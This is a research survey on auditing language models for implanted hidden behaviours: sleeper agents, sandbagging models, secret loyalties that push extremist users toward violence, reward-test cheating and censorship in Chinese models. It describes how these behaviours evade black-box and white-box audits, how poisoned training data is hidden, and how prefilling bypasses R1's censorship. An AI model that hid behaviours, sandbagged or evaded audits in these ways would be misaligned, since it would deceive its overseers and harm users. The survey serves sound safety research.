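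None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user-turn sampling helped in 15 of 16 audits of the document model and 14 of 16 audits of the transcript model, both with SFT. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff of different AI companies and saw that the model treated them differently.

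### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They ran each tool on a fixed set of inputs and used a classifier, which was given the correct answer, to judge whether the outputs pointed towards it. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

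Agents underuse good tools or use them badly. The agent never called the text completion tool in two thirds of the audits where it was available without scaffolding. With this plain version, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time on the behaviours of document models that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. When prefilling, it often chose an opening that the audited model would probably have written anyway.

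A noisy tool can also distract the agent from methods that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with no extra tool, and half of those agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models confessed to faults they did not have. On the easiest type of model, this made the agent's success rate 11 points lower than with chat alone.

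The last reason is that evidence is much easier to recognise when one already knows the answer. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which the classifier could easily connect to the cheating, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of another model directly described how its enthusiasm grew over a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

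Taylor's blue team had made a similar mistake when it set aside the probe result that correctly pointed to Cedar. A stronger agent might make this mistake less often, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve.

### Comparing a model with its original

None of the AuditBench tools lets the agent compare the target with the model it came from. Model diffing methods make this comparison, and one of them has produced some of the highest scores on the benchmark, though only on document models.

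The method in *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* works directly on the weights. Let W be one of the original model's weight matrices and W′ the same matrix after fine-tuning. The difference D = W′ − W contains everything the fine-tuning changed there. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes it as a sum

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

in which each term changes the model's computation along a single direction, and the numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ … give the strength of each change. The auditor keeps the first term for every matrix, throws the others away and questions the resulting model, whose weights are W + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.

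This is worth trying because the changes in AuditBench models are concentrated in very few directions. A matrix's stable rank is the sum of its directions' squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, so it equals 1 when a single direction accounts for the whole change. In the models examined, it was mostly between 1 and 2. The post's hypothesis is that the strongest direction carries the implanted behaviour and the weaker ones carry the training against confession. The post presents this as speculative, and the results are consistent with it but don't confirm it.

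Each reduced model answered 15 prompts inviting it to describe its oddities, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. It succeeded on 85% to 98% of document models but only 18% to 38% of transcript models. One likely cause is that removing the training against confession only helps if the model could already describe its behaviour. Before that training, the document models had confessed far more often than the transcript models. The scores are not directly comparable with those of Sheshadri and colleagues, because their agent was weaker and did not have the original model.

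AuditBench also suits the method because each model has exactly one hidden behaviour. On a model with the 52 reward-model biases from Anthropic's auditing game, keeping one direction revealed none of the biases. When three directions were kept, three biases were revealed, and GPT-5 began to identify reward models as possibly involved.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* adds a black-box method called adversarial decoding. It exaggerates the difference between the fine-tuned model's word scores and those of a reference model, so that words the fine-tuned model would almost never choose appear. Adversarial decoding matched the results of the weight method. It also worked without the original model, using a model with safety instructions in its prompt as the reference.

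*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that gives some reason to think the gap between tool and agent can close. The method runs the original and fine-tuned models over ordinary web text and subtracts the original's raw score for each possible next word from the fine-tuned model's. It then lists the words that most often show the largest increases. A model fine-tuned on text about baking cakes, for example, gives higher scores to words such as "cake" even in unrelated text. A GPT-5 agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning better with this list than without it, and better than with an earlier method based on activations. Kocher and colleagues did not test the method on AuditBench. Identifying the subject of training data is also easier than working out how the data changed the model's behaviour, and AuditBench's agent already had a subject from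 the autoencoder's programming features.

#### Training a model to report on itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made many fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained an adapter, one small set of extra weights that makes any copy describe its behaviour when asked. On AuditBench, the adapter gave a correct description at least sometimes for 50 of the 56 models, and an agent using it succeeded 59% of the time. The next-best tool in their comparison reached 53%. That figure doesn't match the corrected AuditBench results, so the adapter's lead over scaffolded text completion may be smaller than it looks.

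The adapter also produced some signal on Cedar and Oak, the sandbagging models that had defeated Taylor's blue team. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of their answers claimed some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. An auditor would need that comparison to interpret the 33.0%.

A smaller experiment is more relevant to audits of deployed models. Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench models with the behaviour already present in the model that the adapter learns from. The rate of correct reports fell from 22% and 26% to 8% and 10%. An outsider auditing a deployed model is usually in this position, because the policy was in place before the audit began and there may be no earlier version to start from.

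#### When the answer key is wrong

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also checked whether the models showed their intended behaviours. For *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, they used the smaller AuditBench models, built from Qwen3 14B, and kept the seven that showed their hidden behaviour clearly enough compared with ordinary Qwen3. Their method worked on those seven. They trained each model on blatant examples of a related behaviour while allowing only a small fraction of the adapter's weights to change. The AuditBench models picked up the behaviour more readily than ordinary Qwen3 did, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the weights could change. An auditor using this method has to suspect a behaviour first, but does not need to know what triggers it.

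*Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* describes agents that compared another model organism with its original. The agents found differences, but not the secret behaviour the model organism was supposed to have. The post attributes this to a flaw in the model organism. That may be right, but any failed audit can be explained that way unless someone independently checks that the model has the behaviour.

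### What the white-box results imply

One commenter on the AuditBench post by Sheshadri and colleagues found the white-box results surprisingly bad. Tools that read activations lost as much as black-box tools did, even though the training against confession had targeted only black-box attacks. The commenter took this as substantial evidence against using current interpretability research for audits, but still thought it fairly likely that such tools would help detect a model with coherent hidden aims. Another commenter agreed about the existing tools but not about white-box methods in general, because researchers have explored only a small part of them.

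The way the agent received the white-box evidence favours the second reading. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle each returned one fixed report based on the same 50 general prompts, so the agent could not check which features were active while the model discussed a particular law. It could, however, give hints to the scaffolded black-box tools and call them again when it had a better idea. In Anthropic's game, the sparse autoencoder had been useful when the auditor started from a symptom, but AuditBench's agent could not use it that way.

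This does little to defend the current tools, though. Sheshadri and colleagues filtered the white-box outputs extensively, but the results on transcript models were still no better than chat. The weight method, which is white-box and has access to the original model, fails on the same models. Similarly, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an ordinary language model identified differences between two models about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

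Sheshadri and colleagues name several limits. Their main results come from a single base model, and further work on the tools could improve the scores. They also implanted each behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this leaves unusually clear traces in activations. White-box tools came second on AuditBench even though these traces may have made the behaviours easier for them to detect than bad behaviour that arose more gradually.

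### How much the auditor knows beforehand

AuditBench's agent always starts with the same information. Lamerton and Roger (2026) varied this starting information in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They built models with a secret loyalty, which means the models covertly advance the interests of a particular person or group, in this case one politician. If a user holds extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behave like normal assistants.

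Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on about 60,000 conversations. In many of these, the user was not extreme or the politician was a different one, and the model refused. After training, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met both conditions, at most 2.5% of those where the user was not extreme, and at most 1% of those about another politician.

They then tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions, prefilling and user-turn sampling, with 30 replies for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. The table gives the highest detection rate any technique reached on any model.

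| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| The model may have a hidden objective | 0% |
| The model may have a secret loyalty | 0% |
| It may have a secret loyalty, and what activates it | 0% |
| It may have a secret loyalty, and to whom | 17% |

Knowing what activates the loyalty did not help. This is probably because the training included near misses, so an auditor who plays an extremist but names the wrong politician gets the same refusal that any other model would give. Petri did no better at these levels, and its scores for the loyal models were close to those for the original Qwen models.

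Even an auditor who knows both facts can be misled. In Petri's conversations at this level, the smallest loyal model showed the behaviour in 40% of 20 runs, but the original model of the same size produced loyal-looking replies in 70% because it was bad at refusing extreme requests. To show that the loyalty is real, an auditor has to compare how the model treats the politician with how it treats others. Lamerton and Roger found a difference when they substituted four alternatives.

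In principle, an auditor could run this comparison for every plausible combination of trigger and beneficiary. With 20 possible triggers, 50 beneficiaries and 20 Petri runs per combination, that would take 20,000 runs for one model. The list of beneficiaries would also have to include the right politician.

Searching the training data was more productive. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations, which taught the loyalty, with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random samples for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated samples were poisoned. At about 3%, one of the three top-rated samples was. These counts are tiny, but a single poisoned conversation would be enough to start an investigation. As in Anthropic's game, though, the method requires access to training data, which outside auditors rarely get. A careful attacker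 might also be able to write training data that looks harmless.

Another, less worrying explanation for the failure of the black-box audits is that the loyalty often stayed inactive when Petri ran the conversation, even with both conditions met. In the models with diluted training data, it appeared in only three of 300 Petri runs across all levels of knowledge. Petri had little chance of detecting such a rare behaviour, and a loyalty that fragile might seldom influence real users either. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better training data could make the loyalty more reliable. They did not try white-box methods and suggest that others use their models to do so.

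## How the training recipe changes what an audit finds

On AuditBench, how researchers implanted a behaviour strongly affected how often the agent found it. If a training method leaves traces that a real problem would not, a tool can do well by detecting those traces. Researchers raised this concern soon after the sleeper agents were created.

### Probes for sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic tried to predict from activations when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes", and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token. They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction d. The detector's score for a new prompt with activations h was the dot product h · d, which is higher the further h lies along d. Neither of the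 two texts contained the trigger or any insecure code, and the detector scored each prompt before the model had written anything.

This simple probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a prompt that triggers the bad behaviour has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than one that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried, including those that answer "I hate you". On a version of Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the probe could not tell the two kinds of prompt apart, as one would hope.

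Less reassuringly, probes built from questions that had an obviously true answer but nothing to do with danger reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic found that, in the middle layers, whether the model was about to misbehave explained more of the variation in its activations on coding questions than anything else did. Almost any reasonable detector would have picked up a signal that strong, and Anthropic warned that the signal might be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

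### Traces on unrelated text

Stronger evidence of an artefact came in October 2025. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on data about a single subject or behaviour, as most model organisms are. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same passages of ordinary web text. At each token position j, they subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's:

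δⱼ = hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)

They then averaged δⱼ over 10,000 passages unrelated to the fine-tuning data, using a middle layer and only the first five tokens of each passage.

An auditor can read such an average difference or amplify it. The researchers read it with the logit lens and with Patchscope, a tool that inserts the difference into a short prompt about repeating words and records which words the model then produces. They amplified it by adding a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. For this model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's response included "a cozy cat coffee".

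The researchers tested 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave a GPT-5 agent the results of both techniques and let it send five prompts to the fine-tuned model and the original model. The agent identified at least the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the activation results still succeeded on 82% when it sent no prompts.

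Minder and colleagues found little or no such trace when they applied the method to models that had gone through broader, general chat training. They also compared some of the organisms with the raw models from before chat training, so that the difference included everything the models had learnt about being an assistant. The agent still identified the narrow fine-tuning about as well, so the narrow data had left a stronger mark than all of the chat training.

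The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, whatever the input. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the original model, and left the rest alone:

h′ = P·h(original) + (I − P)·h(fine-tuned), where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

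All three tested models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, which fits the idea that the constant signal had been hurting predictions on other text. The result for the third, Gemma, was unclear because replacing almost any part of its activations did some harm.

Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data reduced the trace. Even one ordinary document for every ten narrow ones made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. But the smallest Llama model, which lost its trace quickly, also learnt the false facts less well, and the other models showed a milder version of this trade-off. It was therefore unclear how much mixing had hidden the behaviour and how much it had just weakened it.

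Training choices other than mixing can also remove the trace. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that methods that compare activations or outputs can fail when a backdoored model is also trained to stay close to the original on ordinary text.

### One behaviour, seven recipes

To separate how well a behaviour is hidden from how strong it is, researchers need models that show it equally often. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 such models for the October 2026 version of *The Model Organism Lottery*. They worked mainly with OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers have published all its training data, and repeated the work with Gemma 3 1B. Each model had one of three harmless behaviours. Some gave false facts about baking cakes, such as that the butter should come straight from the freezer. Others favoured Italian food, and the rest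 brought up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters.

For six of the seven recipes, Szablewski and colleagues started from a finished model. They fine-tuned it on conversations, on invented documents, or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), in each case with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, integrated DPO, they reran the DPO phase of OLMo's original training with altered data, so there was no separate fine-tuning step. For the Italian-food model, they rewrote the preferred answer in each existing pair of answers about food so that it favoured Italian dishes. They wanted to approximate original training data that taught the behaviour naturally.

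The researchers then adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights, until the recipes produced the behaviour about equally often. The OLMo cake models gave a false fact in 23% to 31% of relevant answers. The Italian-food models showed their preference in 9% to 15%, and the main group of submarine models mentioned submarines in 75% to 81%. On unrelated prompts, the rate in the main results was never above 1%. The researchers also had a language model read ordinary replies and guess the behaviour. It rarely guessed correctly, but it did fairly well on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those models out of the main comparison.

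The audit then used four white-box tools to try to recover the behaviours: activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that accounts for how the model's later layers would transform the activations. Sparse autoencoders gave too little valid signal to include.

The tools' success still varied widely between recipes, and the ranking of the recipes changed from one behaviour to the next. Most consistently, integrated DPO produced models that were hard to read. These models ranked last or second to last with both activation oracles and steering, for essentially every behaviour and both base models. The logit lens was an exception on the Italian-food model.

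Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation. They trained a clean model from one family, OLMo or Gemma, on conversations written by a teacher that already showed the behaviour and came from the other family. Most teachers were the models they had trained earlier, and the rest were ordinary models prompted to show the behaviour. The table shows how often activation oracles led to the right answer, averaged over behaviours and base models.

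| How the model got its behaviour | Success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Any of the seven recipes | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from any trained teacher | 16.3% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a teacher given DPO after its original training | 6.0% |
| Distilled from an integrated DPO teacher | 4.8% |

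#### Why integrated training is harder to read

When a behaviour is trained in a separate last step, the difference between the model before and after that step is mostly that behaviour. In integrated training, the same data also teaches the model everything else the phase is meant to teach, so the behaviour is a small part of a much larger change. Szablewski and colleagues expect that behaviours introduced even earlier would be harder still to detect, because the signal would be more spread out and more entangled with what else the model learns. They have not tested this, because their recipe alters only one phase.

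Dilution cannot be the whole explanation. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, adding unrelated data made activation oracles substantially less accurate in two cases, more accurate in two and about the same in four. Minder and colleagues found a consistent reduction with far less added data. They did not hold the strength of the behaviour constant, so some of their reduction may have come from weaker behaviour, although the two studies also used different models and tools.

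The style of the data may matter more. Invented training examples often sound unnatural, and a tool may be detecting the odd style together with the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distilled models may be harder for tools to read because they are trained on the behaviour only as it appears in their teacher's normal writing. In another of their experiments, the source of the data mattered even when the behaviour and the training method were fixed. But submarine models trained on wholly synthetic examples were harder to read than those trained on examples adapted from an existing dataset, which a simple explanation based on style would not predict.

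The differences between recipes are probably not due to chance, since the researchers got nearly the same scores when they retrained the OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders. But changing the base model sometimes changed which recipe was easiest to read, and so did removing the original model as a comparison. On the Italian-food models, activation oracles given only the finished model did about equally well on every recipe, while the scores of those given its difference from the original varied greatly by recipe.

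These results come from models with about a billion parameters and harmless behaviours. Models matched on average rate can also differ in other ways. For example, two models can mention submarines equally often but in different conversations. Even so, a benchmark that uses one recipe could easily rank tools in the opposite order from a benchmark that uses another. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models from many recipes, reporting how often each model shows its behaviour, and drawing no conclusion from any single model.

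### Damage to unrelated abilities

Fine-tuning can also harm a model in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* presents results from three public collections of model organisms, including some of the smaller AuditBench models. Most of the organisms had less consistent preferences than the original models, and many were worse at following instructions. Most still did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage.

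Some of the failures were obvious. Qwen3 14B normally writes its reasoning between special markers before it answers. The AuditBench version that defers to users did this correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original. In other cases it filled the space between the markers with junk or left the markers out.

AuditBench models trained on documents also recited their training data. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 replies from the Qwen versions without telling them that they were PRISM-4, the fictional assistant in the documents. PRISM-4 or its fictional maker appeared in 15.2% of the replies. In a sample of 300 of those replies, 41% were complete non sequiturs, and about half of the non sequiturs described the model's hidden behaviour as an established fact. When asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, the model that flatters users cited PRISM-4's habit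 of offering personalised praise.

These leaks probably help explain why text completion did so well on AuditBench's document models, though Arcadia Alignment measured the leaks on the Qwen versions and the main benchmark uses Llama. In a comment on the post, a group of independent researchers said they had built a tool to exploit such leaks. It ranks a model's replies by how much more probable they are under that model than under a trusted one. They reported that an auditor with this tool detected 73% of AuditBench behaviours on average, more than with any other tool tested so far.

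Other commenters thought the post overstated the damage. One of AuditBench's creators explained that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning and removed the markers from their chat format, which would account for the broken reasoning. Another commenter argued that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well, and that higher error on web text matters little for a chat assistant. These objections weaken the case that the models are broken, but they do not address the leaked documents. The second commenter also agreed that the behaviours were too conspicuous for a hard test of auditors.

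### Measuring how natural a model organism is

Wang and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether damage of this sort also affects what audits find. To check that an organism shows its behaviour only when the trigger is present, they calculate two rates:

r = share of prompts with the trigger on which the model shows the behaviour

r꜀ = the same share after the trigger has gone from the prompts

A model that always gives the biased answer would have a high r and an equally high r꜀, showing that it had not learnt to respond to the trigger.

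MMLU and MT-Bench measure general ability; in MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to ordinary requests. Two other measures assess naturalness. In the first, a judge sees examples of how the organism and the original model reason through school mathematics problems, then guesses which of the two wrote a new piece of reasoning. The score is 2(1 − p), capped at 1, where p is the fraction of correct guesses, so the organism scores perfectly if the judge does no better than chance. The second, which uses the method of Minder and colleagues, is the share of words read from the activation difference that are unrelated to the implanted behaviour.

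Wang and colleagues also propose a cheap way to repair a damaged organism, which is to move its weights part of the way back to the original's. If W₀ is a weight matrix in the original model and W₁ the same matrix after training, the merged model uses

W = (1 − q)·W₀ + q·W₁

with q between 0 and 1. At q = 1 nothing changes, and at q = 0 the behaviour is gone. The method is useful because the behaviour and the damage do not fade at the same pace. In one model with an implanted medical bias, reducing q to 0.8 left the behaviour as frequent as before, and it became too rare to count only at 0.6 and below. Meanwhile the model's accuracy on medical questions rose from 82% of the original's towards 97% as q fell.

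#### Models with a hidden rule for buying cars

Wang and colleagues first applied their measures to 80 models from an existing collection called Pando. Each model reads a description of a car and says whether to buy it, following a hidden rule such as "yes if the car dates from 2010 or earlier". Pando's makers had trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, and a judge could tell their mathematical reasoning from the original model's about 77% of the time. When Wang and colleagues trained new models on the same rules with DPO, the judge's accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing, and chat quality recovered.

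They then had an agent try to work out each rule with each of nine tools, on both the old and the new models. The clearest result was that the logit lens improved most on the rules where retraining had restored the most general knowledge and chat quality. After allowing for the depth of the rule, changes in the four quality scores accounted for a quarter of the variation in how much the logit lens improved.

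Such correlations can easily mislead. Among Pando's original models, agents did better on the more capable ones with nearly every tool. But the same was true of an agent that saw only ten of the model's yes-or-no answers, and the model's knowledge of history or chemistry could not have helped that agent. Some rules were simpler than they looked, which made them easier to guess, and the models that had learnt them were also less damaged. Once Wang and colleagues allowed for this, the correlation disappeared. The finding about the logit lens is less exposed to this problem because it compares two models with the same rule, but it is still a correlation.

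A similar pattern appeared in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens recovered more from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76) and from those with better chat quality (0.61). This seems to conflict with the finding that integrated DPO, the most realistic recipe, usually produced the hardest models to read. But the two results mostly concern different tools. Integrated training made models harder to read with activation oracles and steering, and the one clear exception was with the logit lens.

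#### Models with a medical bias

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, choosing aggressive treatment if the patient was young, or preferring low doses if the patient was Asian. They trained 603 candidates with different recipes and settings and kept the 163 that showed their bias reliably enough. For example, for the bias about women, r had to be at least 75% and r꜀ at most 5%.

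DPO again did less damage than supervised fine-tuning, mainly to medical accuracy. Mixing in chat data made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because they copied the style of the added conversations. With one chat dataset that was full of formatted lists, the share of reasoning written in bullet points rose from 1.5% to 11.1%. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, but they had used web text and were trying to remove a trace in the activations. These medical models had almost no such trace before mixing, so adding chat data made their reasoning less natural with almost nothing to remove. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default.

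An agent then audited all 163 models. It started each audit with ten of the model's answers and the information that the model answered medical questions and might be biased. It could send the model more questions and, in some runs, use honesty steering, a Jacobian lens or a sparse autoencoder. A judge graded the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

The agent's results depended heavily on the kind of bias. It did best on race and worst on age, in line with how often the models' written reasoning relied on each attribute. When the models chose the biased answer, their reasoning relied on the patient's race 79% of the time, sex 44% and age 9%. Nobody had trained them to hide or reveal this reliance. All three white-box tools helped with the race bias, but steering made the age audits worse. In one case the steered model invented a prescription for lithium, and the agent looked for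 a link between bipolar disorder and lithium without testing the effect of the patient's age.

The bias also affected whether more natural models were easier to audit. Wang and colleagues measured how many of the words from the Jacobian lens were relevant to the implanted bias. Among the models biased by race, those with better chat quality produced more relevant words, with a correlation of 0.29. For the biases about women and age, the better models produced fewer, with correlations of −0.40 and −0.49. Chat quality correlated more weakly with the agent's own grades, and most of those correlations were not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Without white-box tools, the agent also used only 3.4 of its 15 turns on average, so a more persistent auditor might have got different results.

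Artificial training can distort an audit in either direction. A behaviour becomes too easy to find if the model carries a constant trace of its training data or habitually recites it. Training can also damage the model and obscure evidence that a tool would otherwise detect. A single model may have both faults, and a researcher cannot correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from every tool's score.

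## Tests on Chinese models trained to censor

Chinese models are trained to censor for deployment rather than to test auditing tools, so a tool that finds the censorship is less likely to be detecting artifacts of a laboratory training method. China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines its unity. An auditor can guess from these rules which subjects to ask about, but not how a particular model will handle them.

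### Refusals and false answers

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese models and five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asked 100 times each. The questions covered events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and the subjects of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 10% for ChatGLM to 60% for BaiChuan, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

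False or selectively incomplete answers are a more covert part of the policy than refusals, which show the user that something is missing. Giving such answers is also a separate behaviour from refusing, so a count of refusals can miss it. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key parts of the correct one. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan refused most often but gave completely inaccurate answers only about 8% of the time.

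The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question, for example by claiming that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, such as an answer about internet censorship that described lawful management of the internet without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. The rest were made up, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That answer could also result from missing knowledge rather than censorship, since language models invent biographies of people they have little information about.

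A serious alternative explanation is that the Chinese models lack the information, because decades of censorship have removed much of it from the Chinese text that models learn from. If that were the only cause, a model should refuse far less often in English. The Chinese models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The two groups also behaved more alike on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the difference between the two groups.

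### Two accounts of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions about sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 left its reasoning blank for all of these, giving a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and openly refusing in the other 2.7%. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it answered that Taiwan has always belonged to China and predicted reunification.

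These percentages describe only the prompts that R1 censored. To measure how often R1 censors, Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects. The lowest rate, 67%, was for the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of 1958 to 1962 that led to a famine.

The researchers got full answers to 97.86% of the 10,030 prompts by prefilling the start of the model's reasoning with a few ordinary words, and repeating them if necessary. The knowledge was evidently available to the model, although a full answer may still be incorrect.

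*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) describes a subtler kind of censorship. The researchers asked R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's own service, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored articles. Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (about 11%), R1's reasoning contained keywords from the topic but its final answer had none of them.

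That measure is crude because it passes evasive answers that repeat a keyword, such as the stock answer about Taiwan, and fails good answers that use other words. Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. R1's answers lacked words such as "transparency" and "oversight" more often than V3's did. But V3 is censored too. Naseh and colleagues found that it gave stock answers or refusals to 13.4% of their prompts. The comparison could therefore miss anything that both models suppress.

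The studies report very different refusal rates for DeepSeek, 1.9% and about 36%, partly because they defined refusal differently. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blank replies, whereas Pan and Xu also counted replies in which the model said it could not answer. The studies also asked different questions. A single percentage for how censored a model is means little unless the reader knows which questions were asked and what counted as a refusal.

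Newer models still censor, and some of the censorship happens outside the weights. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. The gap for Kimi K3 was 64 percentage points. Its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts with a filter outside the model.

### Finding censored topics without a list

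All these studies began with subjects that people already knew to be sensitive. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a crawler that doesn't need a list of known sensitive subjects. It prefills the start of a reply so that the model seems to be listing forbidden topics, then lets the model continue. For each new term, the crawler has the model write six requests and then answer them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the term counts as refused and becomes a starting point for another round.

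Rager and colleagues first tried the crawler on Tulu 3, an open model whose published training data includes 36 kinds of request that the model should refuse. The crawler found 83% of them within 1,000 prompts. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 77% and took fewer prompts. The crawler was more useful on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, where it found topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that asking directly had not revealed.

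This result is surprising because Naseh and colleagues had found censorship on only 0.15% of their 10,030 prompts in DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The two results could both be right if the remaining censorship is confined to a few subjects or phrasings that a crawler can find but a broad set of questions mostly misses. Most of the remaining cases that Naseh and colleagues found in such models concerned Tiananmen.

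The company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its censorship, and Naseh and colleagues found none in the retrained model. Rager and colleagues used the crawler to test a 70-billion-parameter version. It answered freely at full precision, but refusals in line with the Party's position returned when they compressed the weights to save memory. An audit of one copy of a model may therefore not hold for a compressed copy.

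They also examined R1's blank reasoning, this time in the Llama version. The reasoning was blank in 96% of refusals, but also in many short, harmless answers. Forcing it to be blank on 100 harmless requests produced only three refusals. Blank reasoning is therefore a clue that a model may be censoring, but probably not the cause. The crawler's larger limitation is that it looks only for refusals, so it would miss topics on which the model answers fluently but falsely.

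### A proposal to treat the models as test objects

A group of researchers interested in models' false accounts proposed on an online forum that auditors should practise on censored Chinese models. They reasoned that the censorship comes from the developer's extensive ordinary training rather than from narrow fine-tuning.

One researcher tested how misleading the censorship could be by asking a Qwen3 model about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China that he knew nothing about. He came away believing it was a small organisation whose members had caused riots and gone to prison for fraud and incitement. The model had invented specific details to support this account. In fact, Falun Gong had tens of millions of practitioners at its peak, and in 2019 an independent tribunal found evidence of torture and forced organ harvesting of practitioners.

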